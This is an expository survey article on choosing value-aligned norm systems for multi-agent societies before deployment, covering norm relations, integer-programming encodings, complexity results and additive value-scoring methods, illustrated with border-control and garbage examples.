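# Off-line norm selection for value alignment: choosing a norm set before deployment

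## What it means to choose norms before deployment

Off-line norm selection is the choice of a set of rules for a society of agents before that society starts to run. The agents may be people, robots or computer programs. Often the chooser wants the rules to match the society's moral values, and the task is then called value-aligned norm selection. It belongs to the field of normative multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with rules that govern many independent decision-makers. An engineer writing traffic rules for a warehouse full of robots faces broadly the same problem as a city council choosing among two thousand proposals from residents.

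### Agents, norms and values

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that pursue their own goals in a shared environment, where what one agent achieves depends on what the others do. A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action for certain agents under certain conditions. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, write it compactly as an operator (obligation, permission or prohibition) applied to an addressee and an action. The designer starts with a set of candidate norms, N, and enacts a subset of them, called a norm system and written Ω.

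Moral values include civility, safety and equality. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar adopt the definition "the moral objectives worth striving for". Societies share many values but rank them differently. A value system represents a society's values as a set V and their ranking as an ordering ⪰, where v ⪰ w means that the society prefers v at least as much as w. A norm promotes the values it supports and demotes the values it harms.

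Conduct either complies with an applicable norm or violates it, whereas it can further a value to different degrees. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) therefore models norms as conditions that conduct must satisfy and values as objectives to pursue within those conditions. It also points out that the norms in force may fail to promote the values that regulation is meant to serve, in which case even perfect compliance does not help. Value-aligned norm selection tries to detect that failure before the norms are deployed.

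An example from Serramia Amoros (2021), in *Value-aligned norm selection*, shows the pieces together. Two people walk to work every day, and one of them finds garbage blocking the way. Throwing it aside is quick but may hit the other walker. Carrying it to the bin clears the path and may make the carrier late. There are three candidate norms:

- n₁ permits people to throw the garbage aside. It promotes timeliness and demotes civility.
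- n₂ obliges them to take it to the bin. It promotes civility and demotes timeliness.
- n₃ prohibits hurting anyone when throwing garbage. It promotes timeliness, because quick disposal remains possible when nobody is near, and it leaves civility where it was, because nobody gets hurt but the path stays dirty.

The designer cannot sensibly enact n₁ and n₂ together. A society that puts civility first has reason to choose n₂, while a society of emergency workers in a hurry has reason to choose n₁. Both societies choose from the same candidates and differ only in how they order the values.

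### Before the run or during it

Off-line and on-line design differ in who chooses the norms, what information they use, and when the choice can be revised. In off-line design, a designer or legislator chooses the norms before any agent acts. She works from what she can know at that point: what the agents can do, which goals they may have, how the society ranks its values, and perhaps how a simulation of the society behaves. The norms then stay fixed while the society runs, and changing them means solving the problem again. In on-line design, the norms form or change during the run in response to what the agents do. A central program or the agents themselves may make the decision, which can be revised at any point in the run.

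Off-line norm selection can use feedback from behaviour, as long as the feedback arrives before deployment. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) test norms in a simulated society, measure the results and adjust the norms accordingly. Their approach resembles on-line design, but they are right to call it "fundamentally off-line" because the society they observe is a model of the one they mean to regulate.

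According to the same authors, off-line design suits systems whose composition the designer knows in advance. It works poorly in open systems, where participants come and go and the norms may have to adapt to whoever is present.

### Selection, synthesis and emergence

The timing of the choice doesn't determine where norms come from. Norm selection picks a subset from a finite list of ready-made norms. Norm synthesis constructs the norms, or sets the numbers in norms whose form is already fixed, such as the rate in a tax rule. In norm emergence, nobody designs the norms; agents imitate, learn from and sanction one another until a regularity takes hold. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) repeats the classical description of such a regularity as one that is not explicit in any single agent's code.

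The literature does not consistently separate how norms arise from when they are chosen. Serramia Amoros treats emergence as bottom-up and synthesis as top-down, and separately distinguishes off-line from on-line. Montes and Sierra use timing alone and list emergence as one kind of on-line synthesis. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* classifies work by Serramia and colleagues on optimal consensus norms as norm emergence, although an optimiser computes these norms rather than their emerging from a population's behaviour. Two axes work better than one because a central authority can also create norms on-line. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) summarises one example, IRON, a program that writes conflict-free norms at run-time.

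Part of the difficulty is that "norm" has two meanings. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, distinguish conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that spread through a population, from prescriptions, which an authority issues. Off-line selection deals only with prescriptions, because nobody can select a convention in advance. One can, however, prescribe behaviour that might otherwise have emerged as a convention.

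Selection is closer to synthesis than either is to emergence. If the list of candidates contains every norm that anyone could write down, picking from it amounts to constructing the norms. In practice, the two differ in the size of the search and in who drafts the norms. Selection starts from a manageable number of norms that somebody has already drafted, each acceptable on its own.

### From traffic rules for robots to moral values

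In computer science, the off-line problem began as a problem of avoiding collisions. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a Stanford project that planned to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. If one person wrote all the programs, every new robot would mean reprogramming the rest. If the robots negotiated or appealed to a central controller whenever two were about to collide, they might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle way, a "social law" that every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

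How much freedom a traffic law leaves robots greatly affects how long their trips take. On an n × n grid, a crude law sends every robot round one fixed circuit through all the squares. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a square next door. A subtler law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours and are few relative to the size of the grid, also prevents collisions, and a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes roughly t + 2n. A trip of length n therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid.

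In the general version of the problem, each agent has a finite set of states and a set of actions that move it between them. A social law is a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action wherever a given condition holds. Some states are "focal", meaning that an agent may want to get from any of them to any other. A law is useful if, for every pair of focal states, an agent has a lawful plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. The Useful Social Law Problem is to find a useful law or report that none exists. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable, but it also takes away actions that an agent might need.

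Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed law is quick, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of three-part "or" clauses all true at once, and turns each clause into a step that the agent has to take. The agent can take the step with an action that stands for one part of the clause, but that action works only if the law forbids the action that stands for that part's negation. A law that gets the agent from the first state to the last therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. The difficulty lies in making many local prohibitions consistent with one another, and it remains in every later version of norm selection.

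The result is less discouraging off-line than on-line because, as Shoham and Tennenholtz observe, a designer computes the law only once and can wait for it. They also found that the problem takes polynomial time if an agent's state breaks up into a few small components (location, orientation, arm position) and only a handful of laws bear on each component. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) enlarges the class of laws by allowing conditions in a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about, and synthesis remains NP-complete.

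A useful law in this sense is merely good enough, and there may be several. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing among them. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) illustrates minimality with three factories that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law that assigns each factory its own day needs six prohibitions, but barring a different factory each day also saves the fish and needs only three. Finding the smallest such law is NP-hard in general, even when all agents act only once and simultaneously.

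Shi and Naumov draw on Hayek and Nozick to defend the seemingly technical criterion of minimality, arguing that fewer prohibitions mean more individual freedom. So this work relied on a moral value before anyone treated moral values as an input. Because that value was built into the criterion, a designer whose society cared more about something else had no way to specify that priority.

Thomas Ågotnes and Michael Wooldridge (2010) loosened this by treating the design of a social law as an optimisation problem. Their designer has several objectives of different value, and imposing a law has a cost, so she looks for the law with the best balance of benefit and cost. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) continue this line of work in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, which lets the agents behave strategically and models the synthesis of a law as a procurement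 auction.

Moral values became an explicit criterion in 2017, in work by Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues that addressed public policy as much as robots. They mention that Madrid's participation portal was hosting more than two thousand local proposals. In their model, a regulator chooses from a given list of norms, weighing how many of the candidates the chosen norms represent, what they cost and which moral values they support. The selection problem is NP-hard even without costs and values. Serramia Amoros then made alignment with a value system the goal of selection, and in the same year Montes and Sierra applied that goal to norm synthesis, using a toy society that collects and redistributes taxes.

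### The form that all the methods share

For all their differences, these methods solve one problem:

Ω* = arg max alignment(Ω, (V, ⪰)), over all Ω in 𝒮

Here 𝒮 is the collection of permitted norm systems, (V, ⪰) is the value system, and "arg max" selects the member of 𝒮 with the greatest alignment. This requires only a ranking of the norm systems from best to worst, not a numerical score for each. Montes and Sierra use nearly the same formula in their 2022 article, but with an unordered set of values, because their basic procedure runs a separate search for each value.

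In Sileno and Zurek's model, an agent picks the action that best serves some value from among those the norms allow. In norm selection, the designer optimises the norms themselves, choosing once, for everybody, which actions to allow.

To turn the formula into a procedure, a method has to supply a space of norm systems to search, a link from norms to values, and a rule for comparing one norm system with another. The main families differ as follows. (A sound norm system is one that contains neither conflicting nor redundant norms.)

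| Family | Space of norm systems | Link from norms to values | Rule for comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Sound subsets of N | A number for each norm and value | Highest weighted total |
| Lexicographic | Sound subsets of N | Labels such as "promotes" | Most preferred first, the rest to break ties |
| Outcome-based | Parameter settings for a fixed family of norms | Measurements on a simulated society | Highest alignment score |

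The additive and lexicographic families come mainly from Serramia and colleagues and search the same space. Additive methods let enough support for less preferred values outweigh a more preferred one, which lexicographic methods were designed to prevent.

The deeper disagreement is about how to link norms to values. Serramia and colleagues generally have the designer state which norms promote which values, and the algorithm uses those statements to select norms. Montes and Sierra object that such statements come without further justification, and hold that only the outcomes a norm brings about can show whether it supports a value. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) gives the simplest version of the outcome-based idea: norms change which transitions between states a world allows, and a norm aligns with a value if the new transitions lead to states that rank higher under that value. The objection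 has force, although Serramia Amoros had by then worked out a way to derive the link from judgements about how good or bad the regulated actions are. Measuring outcomes also depends on the designer's judgement, since she must build a simulation and decide which of its features stand for equality or fairness.

The garbage example shows what can go wrong when the link treats norms one at a time. Suppose civility has weight 3 and timeliness weight 2, and each promotion counts as +1 and each demotion as −1. Then n₁ scores 2 − 3 = −1, n₂ scores 3 − 2 = 1, and n₃ scores 2. Three norms have eight subsets, and excluding the two that contain both n₁ and n₂ leaves six. The best of these is {n₂, n₃}, which scores 3. If the weights are swapped, the best is {n₁, n₃}, which scores 4, so the method has worked as it should so far.

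But n₃ scored its 2 points because it lets people throw garbage aside when nobody is near. Since n₂ forbids throwing garbage aside at all, those points shouldn't count when the two norms are combined. The pair is really worth 1, less than the 2 that n₃ scores alone, so the method has picked the wrong norm system. A simulation of the street could have revealed this, because it would have run both norms together. A designer working from a list can also fix the error by declaring n₂ and n₃ redundant and removing the pair from 𝒮, but only if she notices it.

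## Candidate norms and which of them can be enacted together

The designer in the garbage example could repair a bad choice by declaring that two of her norms did not belong together. Every method that selects norms from a list relies on such declarations. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues collect them in what they call a norm net, which consists of the candidate norms N and three relations between pairs of norms:

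- Two norms are exclusive if they cannot be in force at once.
- Two norms are substitutable if they do the same job, so that one of them is enough.
- One norm generalises another if it covers everything the other covers, and more.

Substitutability and generalisation come from earlier work on on-line synthesis, which identified them empirically. A pair of norms may stand in at most one of the three relations.

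### A border with seven candidate norms

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, use the example of a country that has to choose the rules for its airport borders. It has seven candidates:

- n₁ permits everyone to cross the border freely.
- n₂ obliges everyone to show an ID.
- n₃ obliges everyone to show a passport.
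- n₄ obliges everyone to pass a security check.
- n₅ obliges everyone to fill in a customs form.
- n₆ obliges foreigners to fill in the customs form.
- n₇ obliges locals to fill in the customs form.

The norm allowing free crossing is mutually exclusive with each of the other six, because they all require something of people before they cross. The norms requiring an ID and a passport are substitutable. The norm requiring a form from everyone generalises the norms requiring one from foreigners and from locals.

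Exclusivity marks the conflicts that a sound norm system has to avoid, and the other two relations mark the redundancies. To put this into a form that a solver can use, the designer gives each norm nᵢ a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if she enacts the norm and 0 if she does not. Soundness then becomes a list of linear constraints:

| What the constraint rules out | General form | At the border |
|---|---|---|
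| Two exclusive norms | xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 | x₁ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for each j from 2 to 7 |
| Two substitutable norms | xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 | x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 |
| A norm and any norm above it in the hierarchy | xᵢ + xₖ ≤ 1 | x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1 and x₅ + x₇ ≤ 1 |
| All k direct specialisations of a norm, where k > 1 | their sum ≤ k − 1 | x₆ + x₇ ≤ 1 |

The sets {n₁}, {n₃, n₆} and {n₂, n₄, n₅} are sound. {n₁, n₄} is not, because a security check is incompatible with free crossing. {n₂, n₃, n₄} is also unsound, because it requires two documents when one is enough. Of the 128 subsets of the seven norms, 25 are sound, including the empty set. One contains only free crossing. The other 24 combine at most one document (three options), a security check or none (two options) and at most one version of the form (four options).

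The constraint on direct specialisations forbids enacting n₆ and n₇ together because every traveller is either a foreigner or a local, so the two norms are equivalent to n₅. Without this constraint, six more norm systems would be sound, and a regulator who wanted to enact as many norms as possible would always split the form requirement in two. But the constraint assumes that the specialisations together cover every case of the general norm. If the two specialisations of n₅ applied to foreigners and children instead, the constraint would still forbid enacting both, even though local adults would not have to fill in a form.

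Earlier versions of this constraint mistakenly apply to every norm, both in the work of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues and in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018). For a norm with no specialisations, the constraint then requires 0 to be less than 0, so read literally it rejects every norm system. The 2020 version fixes this by applying the constraint only to norms with at least two direct specialisations. Serramia Amoros omits the constraint from a later quantitative method.

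Banning redundancy outright is a policy choice. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that travellers can comply with two substitutable norms at once. A cautious border agency might want two checks in case one fails, but it can enact both in a norm net only if it does not declare them substitutable.

### Choosing the fullest norm system

If every candidate is acceptable on its own, a regulator may want to enact as much of the list as she can. The maximum norm system problem, which does not yet take values into account, is to find the sound norm system Ω with the greatest representation power ρ(Ω), the sum of a number r(n) over the norms n in Ω.

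The simplest choice is r(n) = 1, which counts norms. In the border example, this leaves six norm systems tied at three norms each, and a form for foreigners counts as much as a form for everyone. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues propose two alternatives that reward generality. Inclusion power gives a norm 1 point for itself plus the inclusion power of each of its direct specialisations, so n₅ gets 3 and every other norm gets 1. Generalisation power gives 1 point to each norm at the top of a hierarchy and divides a norm's points equally among its direct specialisations, so n₆ and n₇ get ½ each. Both measures favour combining the form for everyone with the security check and either document.

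The two measures can also disagree. The original 2017 border example has only five norms: free crossing, passport registration, a form for everyone, a form for locals and a form for visitors. The form for everyone, by itself, has the highest inclusion power, with 3 points against 2 for the best pairs. Pairs such as passport registration and the locals' form have higher generalisation power, with 1½ points against 1.

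In the seven-norm border example, free crossing cannot win under any of these measures, because it excludes every other norm and scores 1. Rewarding a norm system for representing many candidate norms favours whichever side of a dispute has drafted more of them, unless the designer has declared those drafts redundant. On a public participation portal, this would encourage people to submit many similar proposals.

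Norms also cost money to establish and enforce, and a regulator may want to count political costs as well. Each norm therefore gets a cost c(n), and the total must stay within a budget b. To trade representation against cost, the regulator maximises

w_r · ρ(Ω)/R + w_c · (y − cost(Ω)/b)

where the weights w_r and w_c add up to 1, and R is the total representation power of the norms that sit at the top of their hierarchies. The variable y is 1 if Ω contains any norm and 0 if it is empty. Without it, enacting nothing would earn full marks for thrift.

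In one version of the five-norm example, free crossing costs 6, because neighbouring countries would object to it. The form for everyone costs 5, and the other three norms cost 2 each. With equal weights and inclusion power, some of the scores are:

| Norm system | Representation | Cost | Score, budget 5 | Score, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport registration | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Form for locals | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
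| Both of these | 2 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Form for everyone | 3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Free crossing | 1 | 6 | over budget | 0.30 |

With the smaller budget, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues report the form for locals and the form for visitors as the two best choices, though passport registration ties with them. With the larger budget, the form for everyone wins, even though the regulator could already afford it with the smaller one. This happens because b is both the spending limit and the number that costs are divided by. Doubling the budget halves the penalty on each unit of cost, so a regulator who receives more money also gives less weight to saving it, even if she doesn't intend to. Dividing costs by a separate fixed number would avoid this.

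### Why the best set is hard to find

Finding a sound norm system is trivial, since any single norm is one; the difficulty is finding the best one. In the Useful Social Law Problem, by contrast, it is already hard to determine whether any acceptable law exists.

The proof that norm selection is NP-hard starts from the maximum independent set problem. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and an independent set is a group of points with no line between any two of them. Finding the largest such group is known to be NP-hard. The proof replaces each point with a norm and each line with an exclusivity relation, and gives every norm a representation power of 1. The sound norm systems are then exactly the independent sets, and the one with the greatest representation power is the largest. A fast method for norm selection would therefore also solve the maximum independent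 set problem quickly.

This 2017 version of the proof is correct. In 2018 Serramia and colleagues added a cost of 1 for each norm, which invalidates the proof. Each additional norm then raises cost as much as representation, so small independent sets count as solutions just as large ones do. Setting all costs to zero repairs the proof. Serramia Amoros uses the same reduction for value-aligned selection, with every norm equally well aligned, so adding values does not make the problem easier in the worst case.

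The encoding in the early papers is strictly a binary integer program, though they call it a linear program. Its variables must be 0 or 1, which generally makes it harder to solve than an ordinary linear program, where fractions are allowed and fast general methods exist. If the designer allowed fractions at the border, she could set x₅, x₆ and x₇ to ½ each. This would satisfy all the constraints among the three forms and give a sum of 1½, although she can enact only one of them. The solver therefore has to search for the best answer in whole numbers.

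### How long a solver took

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so in 2018 Serramia and colleagues measured how long CPLEX, a commercial solver, took on randomly generated norm nets. They generated 27,000 nets of about 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms. The norms were arranged in hierarchies of varying depth and width, about half of which contained a single norm. Exclusivity relations linked only top-level norms and occurred at one of three frequencies. The budget was 25%, 50% or 75% of the total cost of the top-level norms. They weighted representation and cost equally and gave values no weight.

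On an ordinary desktop computer, the hardest cases took at most 1.6 seconds on average with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. Budgets made little difference to solving time. The ratio of generalisation relations to exclusivity relations mattered most. The solver took longer as this ratio fell, with a steep rise near zero, and the hardest norm nets had no generalisation relations. Serramia and colleagues explain that choosing a general norm removes everything below it from consideration at once, whereas after excluding a general norm the solver has to inspect its specialisations.

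The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of exclusivity relations from that of generalisations. As the paper notes, its generator produced more exclusivity relations whenever it produced fewer generalisations, so the hard instances differed from the easy ones in both respects. The ratio is also zero for every norm net without generalisations, however many exclusivities it has, so it does not distinguish among the hardest cases.

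Serramia Amoros later varied the number of related pairs of norms and the share of those relations that were conflicts independently, in 10,000 problem instances, each with 500 norms and value scores to maximise. Most took less than a second to solve. The slowest were mostly those where about 10% of all pairs of norms were related. With fewer relations the solver has little to check, and with many more there are few sound norm systems left to compare. Solving again took longer when a larger share of the relations were conflicts.

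The difference in solving time between easy and hard norm nets was much greater for larger nets. Instances of medium difficulty with 5,000 norms took less than a minute. In the hard group, where a quarter of all pairs were related and half of those relations were conflicts, solving time grew exponentially, and instances with more than 3,000 norms exceeded the one-hour limit. Lists of that length can therefore take longer than the 280 seconds recorded in 2018. All these timings come from synthetic norm nets and from the solvers and computers of their day, so they are better evidence of which norm nets are hard than of how long a solver would take now.

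### What the designer has to supply

All of this assumes that the designer already knows the candidate norms and the relations between them, as Serramia and colleagues state in a footnote. The candidates may have to include existing law. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest adding the norms already in force to the norm net and then either requiring the solver to keep them or letting it drop them. If the solver must keep them, it cannot select any proposed norm that conflicts with one of them.

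Declaring the relations correctly is hard even for five norms. In the five-norm border example used in 2017 and 2018, free crossing is exclusive with passport registration and with the form for everyone, but not with the forms for locals or visitors. Free crossing and a form for locals therefore make a sound norm system, although free crossing was described in 2017 as allowing all passengers to cross "without any additional action". In the seven-norm version of 2020, free crossing excludes every other norm, which fits that description better.

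Adding the two missing exclusivities to the declarations changes which norm systems come out best. The five-norm example has ten sound norm systems, counting the empty one, and the additions remove only the two that combine free crossing with either partial form. But those two are among the four that tie for first place when the regulator counts norms, and Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues report them as the best once values are included. The solver would not have flagged the omission, because it does not check the declarations.

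One remedy is to derive the relations between norms from relations between actions. In Serramia Amoros's method, the designer states which actions cannot be performed together and which are special cases of others, and general rules then determine which norms conflict and which are redundant. Two norms conflict if they oblige or permit actions that cannot be performed together. They also conflict if one forbids an action while the other obliges or permits the same action, a special case of it or a more general one. If two norms both oblige, both permit or both forbid, and the action in one is a special case of the action in the other, the norm on the special case is redundant. An obligation also makes a permission of the same action redundant.

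These rules make the declarations more consistent, but they give wrong results in some ordinary cases. They allow an obligation to take garbage to the bin alongside a prohibition on throwing it aside. The thesis lists this pair as sound, but the prohibition is redundant because anyone who takes the garbage to the bin has not thrown it aside. The rules also exclude a permission to park in a street combined with a ban on parking there in front of a fire hydrant, because they count a general rule and its exception as a conflict. The designer would have to write the exception into the conditions of the general rule.

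Relations between pairs also miss problems that arise only when three or more norms are combined. Travellers might have time for any two of the passport, security and customs queues but miss their flights if they must join all three. *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) allows for this by replacing the three relations with any test that accepts or rejects a whole set. Such a test could check whether people can still get where they need to go, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did. Somebody still has to write the test, and the solver cannot use it directly unless it reduces to linear constraints.

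For long lists of norms, declaring the relations between them may take far more time than running the solver. Serramia and colleagues propose their method for Parlement et Citoyens, a French website whose eleven consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017. Pooled, these form 994,755 pairs. Checking them all at ten seconds a pair would take more than 2,700 hours, while the solver needed about seven seconds for the hardest lists of 1,000 norms. Keeping the consultations separate would cut the number of pairs to around 90,000 if the consultations were of similar size, but would miss any conflict between proposals from different consultations. Serramia and colleagues left the automatic discovery of relations to future work.

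## Scoring a norm set by adding up the values it supports

The designer must still determine which of the sound norm systems best serves the society's values. A simple way is to score each norm on the values it supports and add up the scores. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues did this in 2017 for norms that either promote a value or have no effect on it. In 2018 Serramia and colleagues extended the method to norms that promote or demote values to different degrees. Both versions follow the principle that the more preferred the values a norm system supports, the better the system is. The numbers assigned to the values determine how much support for a minor value it takes to outweigh support for a major one.

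### From an ordering to a score

In the 2018 version, the designer supplies the norm net, an ordering of the values, and a support rate for each norm and value. The ordering may be partial, meaning that some pairs of values can be left uncompared. The support rate is a number from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the norm fully promotes the value, −1 that it fully demotes it, and 0 that it has no bearing on it. A plain yes or no would be too coarse. In an example from Serramia (2018), *Ethics in norm decision making*, permitting a building in a park demotes ecology, but less than permitting someone to cut down a large forest.

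The method first turns the ordering into a weight for each value:

u(v) = ε(v) + the sum of u(w) over every value w immediately below v

"Immediately below" means that no third value lies between the two. The increment ε(v) is a random number above 0 and at most 1, which makes ties unlikely. If s(n, v) is the support rate of norm n for value v, the scores are:

score(n) = Σ s(n, v) · u(v), over all values v

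score(Ω) = Σ score(n), over all norms n in Ω

Suppose respect has a weight of 2 and comfort a weight of 1. If a norm obliging mourners to wear dark clothes promotes respect at 0.8 and demotes comfort at −0.3, it scores (2 × 0.8) + (1 × −0.3) = 1.3.

Serramia and colleagues prove that the total is responsive, which means that replacing a norm with a better one always improves the norm system. The proof takes one line. Suppose Ω contains n but not m, and m scores higher than n. Let Ω′ be what remains of Ω without n. Then

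score(Ω) = score(Ω′) + score(n) < score(Ω′) + score(m),

and the right-hand side is the score of Ω with m in place of n.

This is a weak guarantee. It holds for any weights, even ones that reverse the society's ranking, because the weights determine which norm counts as better. It applies only to comparisons between norm systems of the same size, and the swap may produce a system that isn't sound.

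The 2017 version was also monotonic, meaning that adding a norm always raised the score, because every norm promoted some value and none did harm. This no longer holds with negative support rates. A norm that does more harm than good lowers the total, so a solver that optimizes only for values leaves it out. Serramia Amoros adds a constraint that also excludes norms scoring exactly zero.

### Ties and missing comparisons

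The random increments matter most where the ordering is incomplete. Suppose a society prefers safety to comfort, values safety and privacy equally, and has not compared efficiency with any of them. (This is an example from the 2018 paper, with names added.) Since privacy is level with safety, it must also rank above comfort. The method then tosses a coin to decide which of safety and privacy goes first. If safety wins, the weights are:

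- comfort: ε(comfort)
- privacy: ε(privacy) + ε(comfort)
- safety: ε(safety) + ε(privacy) + ε(comfort)
- efficiency: ε(efficiency)

After the coin toss, safety outweighs privacy, although the society values them equally. Serramia and colleagues regard the toss as fair because each value has the same chance of coming first. But a legislature usually runs the procedure once and enacts the result, and a second run with the same inputs could lead to different recommendations.

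Efficiency fares worse, outweighing comfort half the time, privacy one time in 6 and safety one time in 24 if the increments are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The method in effect ranks efficiency near the bottom, although the designer chose not to compare it with the other values.

Serramia Amoros later required a complete ranking, with ties allowed, because a partial order would require "arbitrary assumptions" about unrelated values. Equally preferred values then get equal weights, and the method involves no randomness. But the designer must compare every pair of values, including pairs on which the society has no settled view.

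### Two scales for the same ranking

Setting every random increment to 1 makes it easier to see how the weights grow. On a chain of four values, from least to most preferred, the 2018 formula then gives weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Serramia Amoros instead sets a value's weight to 1 plus the weights of all the levels below it, not just the next one down. This gives 1, 2, 4 and 8, as does the 2017 formula of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues. The formulas all give the same weights, 1 and 2, in the airport and garbage examples, which have only two values.

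With four values, it shows. In the table below, every norm fully promotes the values listed and has no effect on the others.

| Norm system | Weights 1, 2, 3, 4 | Weights 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One norm for the first value | 4 | 8 |
| One norm for the other three values | 6 | 7 |
| Two norms for the second value | 6 | 8 |
| Three norms for the second value | 9 | 12 |

On the doubling scale, each weight is 1 more than the sum of all lower weights, so a norm that promotes the first value scores higher than a norm that promotes all the others. This holds only when comparing single norms. Two norms for the second value score the same as one norm for the first, and three score higher. Both scales are therefore compensatory, meaning that enough support for less preferred values can outweigh a more preferred one.

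Ties weaken the protection further, because the doubling formula counts each level once, however many values share it. If one value ranks above three equally preferred ones, the formula gives it a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 1. A single norm that promotes all three lesser values then scores 3 and beats a norm that promotes only the top value, which scores 2.

The 2018 scale has problems of its own. On a chain of ten values, the top two have weights of 10 and 9. A norm that promotes the first at 0.8 scores 8, while a norm that promotes the second at 0.9 scores 8.1. Small errors in the support rates can therefore outweigh the society's ranking. Leaving two values uncompared can also change the weight of a third. Suppose one value ranks above two uncompared values, which both rank above a fourth. The top value has a weight of 5, because the formula counts the bottom value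 twice, once through each of the middle ones. If the society then ranks one of the middle two above the other, the top value's weight drops to 4.

### Free movement against safety at the airport

In the seven-norm airport example, free crossing promotes free movement and the other six norms promote safety. Suppose the society ranks free movement first, so free movement has weight 2 and safety has weight 1. Free crossing scores 2. A passport requirement, a security check and a customs form for everyone score 1 each, or 3 together. The method therefore picks these three, although they promote the value the society ranks lower. Serramia and colleagues used this calculation in 2020 to criticise their own earlier method, which they said favours values that many norms support.

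The calculation sets the increments to 1. If the increments are random, free crossing wins when the increment for free movement is more than twice the one for safety. This happens in one run out of four if the increments are uniformly distributed. A legislator could therefore get closed borders from one run of the program and open borders from the next.

It also leaves out demotion, which the 2018 method was designed to include. If free crossing fully demotes safety and each of the other norms fully demotes free movement, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1, each safety norm scores 1 − 2 = −1, and free crossing wins instead. Much milder demotion has the same effect. If every norm demotes the opposing value at a rate of −d, free crossing scores 2 − d and the three safety norms together score 3 − 6d, so free crossing wins when d exceeds 0.2.

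So the airport is a weaker counterexample to the 2018 method than it looks, but the method is still biased whenever norms for a lesser value don't demote the greater one. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues call these "mediocre norms" and warn that several of them can displace one useful norm. Suppose a town ranks safety above comfort and can afford either one norm requiring smoke alarms or three norms against noise. The noise norms demote no value, so the method chooses them with a total score of 3, against 2 for the smoke alarm norm.

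The total also depends on how finely people divide the norms. A security check split into separate norms for bags, coats and laptops, each with a support rate of 1, counts three times. The third norm for a value adds as much to the total as the first, even if the first two already provide most of the benefit.

### Combining values with representation and cost

A regulator may care about values alongside the two criteria she already had, representation and cost. Serramia and colleagues therefore add a third term to the earlier objective:

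w_r · ρ(Ω)/R + w_c · (y − cost(Ω)/b) + w_v · score(Ω)/S

The three weights add up to 1, and S is the sum of the scores of all the candidate norms. Dividing by S is supposed to put value support on a scale comparable with the other two terms.

The paper's example shows that adding up values can give a badly wrong result. In the five-norm version of the border, free crossing can be combined with either a form for locals or a form for visitors. The society ranks free movement above safety, free crossing fully demotes safety, and the other four norms fully demote free movement. Only values count, so w_v is 1. The paper gives free crossing with either form as the two best norm systems. The form for visitors always scores the same as the form for locals. With weights of 2 and 1, the scores are as follows.

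| Norm system | Promotion only | With demotion | With demotion, divided by S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free crossing | 2 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Free crossing and form for locals | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Passport registration | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Passport registration and form for locals | 2 | −2 | 2/3 |

The printed solutions are correct if only promoting values counts, as in the 2017 version of the example. If demoting them also counts, free crossing alone scores highest, and the printed solutions score no higher than enacting no norms.

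The problem is worse in the last column, where the five norms score 1, −1, −1, −1 and −1. Their sum S is −3, and dividing by a negative number reverses the order. Taken literally, the objective selects passport registration with one of the partial forms, the combination with the lowest value score of the ten sound norm systems. This happens whatever the random increments are. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores would fix it. Serramia Amoros avoids the problem by maximising value support alone, without dividing it.

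Even when S is positive, it makes the balance between the criteria depend on the length of the list. If residents send in twice as many proposals of the same kind, R and S both double, but the budget b stays the same. Each norm then scores half as much for representation and values but costs as much as before, so the regulator ends up giving more weight to cost.

### What values add to the solving time

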